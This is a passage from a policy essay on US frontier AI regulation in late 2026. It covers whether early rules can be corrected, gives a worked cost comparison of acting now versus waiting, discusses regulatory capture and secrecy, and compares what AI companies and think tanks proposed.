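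Small losses so far are also weak evidence about the next few years. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models low mainly because their capabilities were limited, and developers are working hard to expand those capabilities. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might also prevent catastrophes such as pandemics, and that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies restricted it. These are serious objections to a ban, but much weaker objections to rules about how a company tests and contains its models.

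### Whether early rules can be corrected

A writer in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, warns that misguided early policies may have irreversible effects, partly because the leading companies can best afford to comply and new ones may never enter the market. Companies, lawyers and officials also build their routines around a rule, which gives them reasons to defend it.

Europe is a partial counterexample. The EU passed the world's most ambitious AI law and then agreed to scale it back within about two years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Businesses can evidently get a rule loosened by complaining loudly.

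Legislators can also write a law so that its mistakes can be corrected. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law that would require a regulator to update minimum safety standards on a fixed cycle and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But the regulator could correct mistakes mainly by making standards stricter. Although standards could change as the science improved, safety margins could never fall below those of the previous cycle, and the regulator could not remove a category of risk. If an early standard demanded too much, companies might have to comply with it until the law expired.

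Having no rule can also be hard to correct, because Collingridge's worry about entrenchment applies as much to waiting as to acting.

### A worked comparison

The case for waiting depends heavily on whether a rule can be replaced later, as a simple example shows. Let L be the expected annual loss from AI incidents without any action, with costs counted over ten years. A rule made now would prevent half of L and cost 10 a year. After three years of learning, a better rule would prevent 60% of L and cost only 4 a year.

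If the first rule can never be changed, its net benefit is 10 × (0.5L − 10), or 5L − 100. Waiting for the better rule gives seven years of benefit, 7 × (0.6L − 4), or 4.2L − 28. Acting now is better when L is above 90.

If the better rule can replace the first one after three years, the last seven years are the same under both choices, so only the first three affect the comparison. In those years, the first rule is worth having if 0.5L is more than 10, so L needs to exceed only 20.

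Now suppose that voluntary effort removes 20% of L during the three-year wait. That adds 0.6L to the value of waiting, and the thresholds become:

| Acting now wins when L exceeds | First rule is permanent | First rule can be replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No voluntary effort | 90 | 20 |
| Voluntary effort removes 20% of L | 360 | about 33 |

Even a modest voluntary effort raises the L needed to justify the permanent rule from 90 to 360, because that rule was only slightly ahead on safety. Over ten years it prevented losses of 5L, against 4.2L for waiting, and voluntary effort cuts that lead from 0.8L to 0.2L. The permanent rule still costs 72 more, so L has to be four times as large to justify it. A replaceable rule avoids most of this problem because the costs of its faults end after the third year.

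If the yearly loss doubles from the fourth year onwards, the threshold for a permanent rule with no voluntary effort rises from 90 to 720, measured by the loss in the early years. It rises because the bigger losses come later, when the better rule would do more good. The threshold for a replaceable rule stays at 20. People who expect AI to become much more dangerous therefore have a strong reason to insist on rules that can be improved.

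The example favors waiting because it assumes that the better rule always arrives. If there is only a 50% chance that it arrives, and voluntary effort continues at 20% for all ten years if it doesn't, the threshold for a permanent rule falls from 360 to about 54. The privacy bill that no legislator sponsored suggests that a 50% chance isn't especially pessimistic.

The same arithmetic supports process rules. Suppose a reporting law costs 1 a year and prevents no incidents directly, but the regulator learns enough from the reports to bring in the better rule a year early. Even with voluntary effort at 20%, the extra year is worth 0.4L − 4, which exceeds the law's ten-year cost of 10 when L is above 35.

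Nobody knows L for frontier AI. L is also an average, so a 1% yearly chance of losing 9,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 90. If the 9,000 represents a loss that a society could not recover from, that society may never get to introduce the better rule in the fourth year.

### Capture, secrecy and public trust

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. This is a particular risk with dialogue, because a regulator that depends on companies for information may adopt their view of which problems matter. Officials who need a developer's continued help also have a reason not to embarrass it.

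Binding rules don't remove the danger, since companies lobby over those too. ARI makes the useful distinction that developers should have input into the standards but should not write them. It would have government examiners do the checking at first. If private verifiers eventually took over most of that work, each developer would choose one and the government would assign another. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the Joint Commitment does roughly the opposite by letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

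Large firms have an advantage in private talks even if every official is honest. They can afford staff in Washington and learn early what the regulator is likely to want. This was one of the complaints about the unpublished White House framework.

Private talks can also expose companies to government pressure. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, worries that the power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression. A July article from the Cato Institute (2026) argues that a system of advance approval would probably punish companies out of political favour. These are good arguments against informal pressure, but they support a published law that allows appeals more than they support further dialogue.

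The public has little trust in either approach. Liu cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) claim in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that only swift legislation can restore trust in AI. That may be optimistic, because giving the government more responsibility won't necessarily reassure people who doubt its competence.

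Keeping these talks secret surely makes things worse. The Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026) asks how people will know a model is safe if nobody publishes the tests or results, and whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable after the government had approved its model. If approval removed that liability, private talks could leave the public less protected than no talks.

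### Where the parties stood in late 2026

By the autumn, several of the companies that binding rules would cover were asking for them. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements because AI that speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI asked Congress, before it adjourned, to require common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting for the few frontier developers. It also endorsed four California bills, and said it had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. Lehane acknowledged that no first step would be perfect, but argued that "the greater risk now is waiting too long to take one".

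The other developers wanted quite different things. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' proposals. Microsoft's proposal dates from 2023, so it may not reflect the company's current view.

| Company | Government control over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
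| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, with no stated position on blocking releases | Independent audits |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | Licences for powerful models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of the licence |
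| Meta | No review before release, but the government gets partly trained models and technical staff | None mentioned |

Meta comes closest to making the case for waiting. It argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month.

Think tanks that oppose heavy regulation also saw a role for Congress. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress needed to act promptly on a national framework. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, thinks a federal law could help consumers and industry, provided it overrides state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, sees that condition as the problem. Bullock called an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws.

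*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposed a bipartisan commission like the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. A commission could easily cause further delay, but Baird would also require some steps immediately, including independent reviewers inside the companies.

Few of these parties still defended having no federal law. The dispute was now over whether the government should be able to stop a release, who should check the companies, and what would happen to the state laws.

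The Next Web points out that a well-resourced developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, so a law requiring it would cost OpenAI little and a smaller rival more. OpenAI responds that the law should exempt companies far from the frontier, which would protect start-ups but not a company trying to become the next frontier developer. Greg Brockman personally backs a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules, while OpenAI endorses several such rules. The Next Web notes that these positions are compatible if what matters is which state rules pass.

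Baird takes the companies' warnings as a sign of real danger because industries do not typically lobby for their own regulation. But Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and competitors complained that the law would protect its market lead.

Opponents of strict rules have interests too. Meta would release its models sooner without such rules, and officials can change an informal framework whenever they like. Safety groups, for their part, gain influence when a danger looks urgent. Cato's criticism of the secret framework is some evidence that its views are sincere, because the administration it criticised largely shares its dislike of regulation.

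A company's support for rules that would burden it is more useful to examine than its motives, which are hard to prove and don't settle whether a rule is good. OpenAI endorsed compulsory outside audits in Illinois, which pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. A government power to block a release could burden the company far more, and OpenAI's proposals leave open whether the government should have it.
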